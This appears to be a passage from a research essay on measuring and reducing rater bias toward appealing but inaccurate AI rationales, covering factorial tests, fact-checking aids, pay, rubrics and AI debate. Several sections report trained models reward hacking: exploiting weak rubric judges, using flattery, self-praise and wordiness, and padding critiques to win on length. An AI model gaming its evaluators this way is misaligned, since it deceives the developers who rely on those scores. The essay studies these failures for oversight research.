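In the third row, people choose the accurate rationale 81% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show that they are good judges, because they could produce it by caring only about accuracy or only about the feature. A developer can distinguish the two using the conflict pairs in the last row, where raters who cared only about accuracy would still choose the accurate rationale 81% of the time, while raters who cared only about the feature would choose it 19% of the time.

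Researchers should test conflict pairs directly instead of predicting them from the other rows, because the two influences may not be additive. If irrelevant neuroscience improves the ratings of bad explanations but not of good ones, a test that used only accurate rationales would find no effect. The model can account for this difference with an added term for accurate rationales that also have the feature. The ratio also depends on the errors in the test, since raters are less willing to overlook a glaring error for the sake of a feature. The ratio becomes unstable when a is close to zero, so researchers should report both coefficients.

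In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one written to be better 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to reverse which was longer and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have chosen the better document only about 56% of the time without the effect of length. Yang and colleagues caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, because a careful analysis covers more exceptions.

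### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect that raters choose the inaccurate rationale in 60% of conflict pairs, when indifferent raters would choose it in 50%. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent judgments they need is

((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194.

The factors 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single choice at 50% and 60%. Testing four features separately takes four times as many judgments. Comparing two rating tasks to see whether a change lowers the figure from 60% to 50% takes about 388 judgments per task.

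Judgments are rarely independent, because the same person usually makes several. If each rater makes m judgments and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the total rises to 281. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a factor of 1.25 when they planned an experiment on how people check AI suggestions. That factor would bring the total here to 243. Reusing the same few rationales also makes judgments correlated, and recruiting more raters doesn't fix that. In the neuroscience experiments, ratings depended heavily on which finding was used, so a test needs many different questions.

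### Building the four versions

Rewriting a rationale to make it simpler can make it false. If a patient has two diseases, deleting one from the diagnosis makes it simpler but inaccurate. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each rationale's text the same and changing the case it explains. With Lombrozo's alien diseases, one rationale could name Tritchet's syndrome, and the other could name both Morad's disease and a Humel infection. A laboratory report would confirm the single disease in half of the cases and the pair in the other half, so each rationale would be accurate half the time.

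Purposes allow all four versions on one question, such as why the heart beats:

- Accurate with a purpose: it beats in order to move blood around the body.
- Accurate without a purpose: regular electrical signals make its muscle contract.
- Inaccurate with a purpose: it beats in order to warm the blood.
- Inaccurate without a purpose: each breath squeezes it.

Breadth is harder to vary without changing accuracy, because an explanation that covers more of the known facts is usually more probable. Researchers need cases where the facts have separate causes, such as a patient whose fever and cough come from a virus and whose rash comes from a new soap. The accurate rationale about the virus covers two symptoms, while a false one about a rare disease can cover all three. Technical detail is the easiest feature to test, because researchers can add a true but irrelevant sentence about the brain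 without making the rationale less accurate. The version without that sentence should have a nontechnical one of equal length.

A language model can write the variants, and the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used helps to keep other features constant. Experts still have to establish which version is true, preferably with sources and without knowing which feature the test is about, because they may share the preference under study. They will also disagree about some rationales. Researchers can drop these, but the remaining errors will then be clearer than those in ordinary responses.

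The choice of questions affects the result too. On the difficult questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, even without an explanation. A factorial test on such questions would give a negative value for *a* that would poorly predict how raters judge other questions.

This test covers only accuracy about the world. Testing faithfulness would take altered inputs, as in the prediction tests.

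### Sources and more time

A rater who can look things up doesn't have to rely on how a rationale sounds. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of fact-checking help for crowdworkers, who judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate and could search the web themselves. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, raters were right 69.3% of the time without the fact-checker's help and 73.3% when they saw its search results and quotations from the sources. This evidence improved their accuracy when the fact-checker's own verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

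As the raters gained practice, their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate than working alone.

Checking is also slow. In the first round, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a 20-sentence response would take about 48 minutes. Checking each statement separately can also miss an explanatory error. Raters can confirm from sources that trees produce oxygen and that animals breathe it, but they also have to check the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

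More time should help most with errors that raters could recognise if they slowed down, such as the false purposes scientists accepted when they had to hurry. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise care, because hurried annotators may judge by superficial features. Recent evidence that this works is mixed. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), but people who spent longer were more accurate in an analysis that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. The researchers didn't assign the times, so careful people may simply have been slower.

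The kind of error mattered more. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what to count. Many false explanations contain the second kind of error, and extra time won't help a rater who doesn't understand the concept.

### Experts and pay

Experts understand the concepts involved, and researchers voting on SciArena penalised bad citations that members of the public rewarded. But the lawyers' response to length suggests that expertise doesn't remove every preference. The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time about which level of quality was better. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' 242 hours of work at $48,500, or about $16 for each of the 3,069 judgments, compared with about a dollar or more for an ordinary annotator's comparison. Using experts is therefore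 more practical for building a test than for judging every response in training.

Paying for correct judgments is cheaper and should make raters look harder for errors. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75 pence bonus, on top of £1.95, for being among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best. Palod and colleagues offered a payment for each correct verdict, which is easier to earn, but they offered it to everyone, so their study can't show whether it helped.

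Paying raters for accuracy also requires a known right answer, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference judgments often don't have one. Because a company can't observe how hard an annotator works, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes mixing in "golden questions" with known answers and basing pay on those. For rationales, the golden questions should include conflict pairs, in which the more accurate rationale is the less appealing one, so that raters who rely on appeal get them wrong. They should also include pairs in which accuracy and appeal agree, because otherwise raters could earn the bonus by always choosing the less appealing rationale.

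Developers should also make an answer no harder to reject than to accept. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply a corrected figure for each error they reported, people reported fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures.

### Separate scores and rubrics

When raters simply choose the better of two rationales, they judge accuracy and clarity together, and each rater may weigh the two differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges agreed on which of two texts was more cautious and which was more direct, but they split two to five on which was better. If raters score accuracy and clarity separately, developers can decide how to combine the scores. For example, they could multiply them so that a clear but false rationale would get a low overall score.

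Separate scores help only if raters can judge each quality independently. A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression influences each score. PRISM participants tended to rate longer answers as more factual. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a halo effect when AI judges scored several qualities of an essay together, and scoring each quality in a separate request halved it. Developers could similarly have raters with access to sources judge accuracy and members of the intended audience judge clarity. This at least doubles the number of ratings, and accuracy raters can still find a clear rationale more believable.

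A *rubric* divides the judgment further, into a list of weighted criteria. The score is the share of the total weight that a response earns, usually according to an AI judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. The model learned to exploit the mistakes of a weak judge. On the medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21%.

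Even after training with the stronger judge, the three AI judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of medical questions when they judged without the rubrics, although they preferred the trained model on 85.8% when they used them. Without the rubrics, their ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The study had no repeated training runs, and AI judges rather than people made the overall comparisons, but all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

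A rubric for the question about the aeroplane wing might give points for mentioning the wing's shape, the speed of the air and the pressure above the wing. The false story about air rejoining at the back edge could earn every point. A penalty for claiming that the air rejoins would catch this error, but someone has to anticipate it. A rubric could also penalise citing purposes that played no part in producing the thing, if the judge knew enough to recognise them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step of training so that the model can't tailor its responses to a fixed list, but this doesn't supply a missing criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models also exploit rubrics through flattery, self-praise and wordiness, which it describes as hard to detect.

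Rubrics also take people longer than direct comparisons. The lawyers needed a median of 4.7 minutes to score one document with an expert's rubric and 1.9 minutes to compare two. When Yang and colleagues ranked documents by their rubric scores, the better one came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. Much of that advantage was associated with length, so it doesn't prove that direct comparisons measure quality better. Unlike a bare preference, a rubric also records what a document earned points for.

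### Critiques and debate

In AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. An opponent trying to win has a reason to point out a cause that a tidy rationale omits, which a rater might otherwise miss. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people and claims about unfamiliar technologies. Each debater was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single AI consultant arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

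The debate group started below 50%, so even random guessing would have raised its accuracy. The final difference between the groups, about nine points, is a fairer measure of the benefit, and with roughly 100 people per experiment it could be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant. The consultant tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong.

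Debate doesn't help every judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments about a sentence, without replies, and found no benefit. Their raters did significantly better with quotations alone. Palod and colleagues used a similar format, with arguments for and against an answer, and got uncertain results, so letting debaters reply may matter.

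Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used critiques as part of a training reward. One copy of a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. With one, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. The peaks were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed

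(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap.

At first, the critics wrote longer and longer and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Training was also slower, since half of each batch went to the critic. The judge's task was to assess the final answer, not the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that critics make rationales more accurate.

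### Measuring a bias and training against it

A factorial test only measures a bias. It can't score a new response because it relies on rationales that experts have already checked. Developers can use it to choose between raters or rating tasks, or to check whether a reward model gives up more accuracy for a feature than people do. They could also train a reward model on the conflict pairs, marking the accurate rationale as preferred, much as in counterfactual data augmentation. The training data would also have to include pairs in which the accurate rationale has the feature, and the test would then need new questions.

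Sources, time, expertise and pay can improve the raters' comparisons that developers use to fit a reward model. But if raters rely on sources, the reward model needs them too, as the missing passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task showed. Jain and colleagues describe an arrangement that could score individual claims directly. An AI fact-checker judges the cases where its confidence is high, and people who can see its quotations judge the rest. Together they judged 91.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

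Developers can also use rubrics, separate scores from AI judges and debates to reward each new response during training. The model then learns to exploit these methods, which does not happen in a one-off experiment with raters. A low f/a before training therefore does not guarantee a low f/a afterwards. Developers would have to repeat the test with rationales from the trained model, whose errors may be harder to see.

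### The value of appeal

An explanation is useful only if readers understand it, so one might object to treating appeal as a contaminant. Suppose 40% of readers understand an accurate but difficult rationale, while 90% understand a false but tidy one. The first leaves 60% of readers without an explanation, and the second leaves 90% with a wrong one. An accurate rationale that 80% understand would be much better than either. A developer would probably not get such a rationale by training a model to avoid everything readers like.

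In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), members of the public consistently preferred explanations by language models, although these scored lower on experts' criteria for good health communication. Readers seem to have preferred them for their clarity, structure and neutral tone. These qualities can help a reader follow an explanation, so readers' preferences can identify real improvements. But the researchers warn that the same qualities can also make an explanation seem more complete and professional than it is.

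In the factorial design, a preference for the feature does no harm when both rationales are accurate. Developers can therefore use experts or sources to rule out inaccurate rationales, then let ordinary readers choose among the rest. They also need to check whether a feature improves understanding or only makes people feel that they understand. One way is to ask readers to apply the explanation, for example by predicting whether a flat wing tilted upwards would also produce lift. If readers do no better with a sentence about the frontal lobes, developers can cut it. If readers do better with one main cause than with five, the shorter account may be preferable despite its omissions, as long as it doesn't imply that nothing else contributed.
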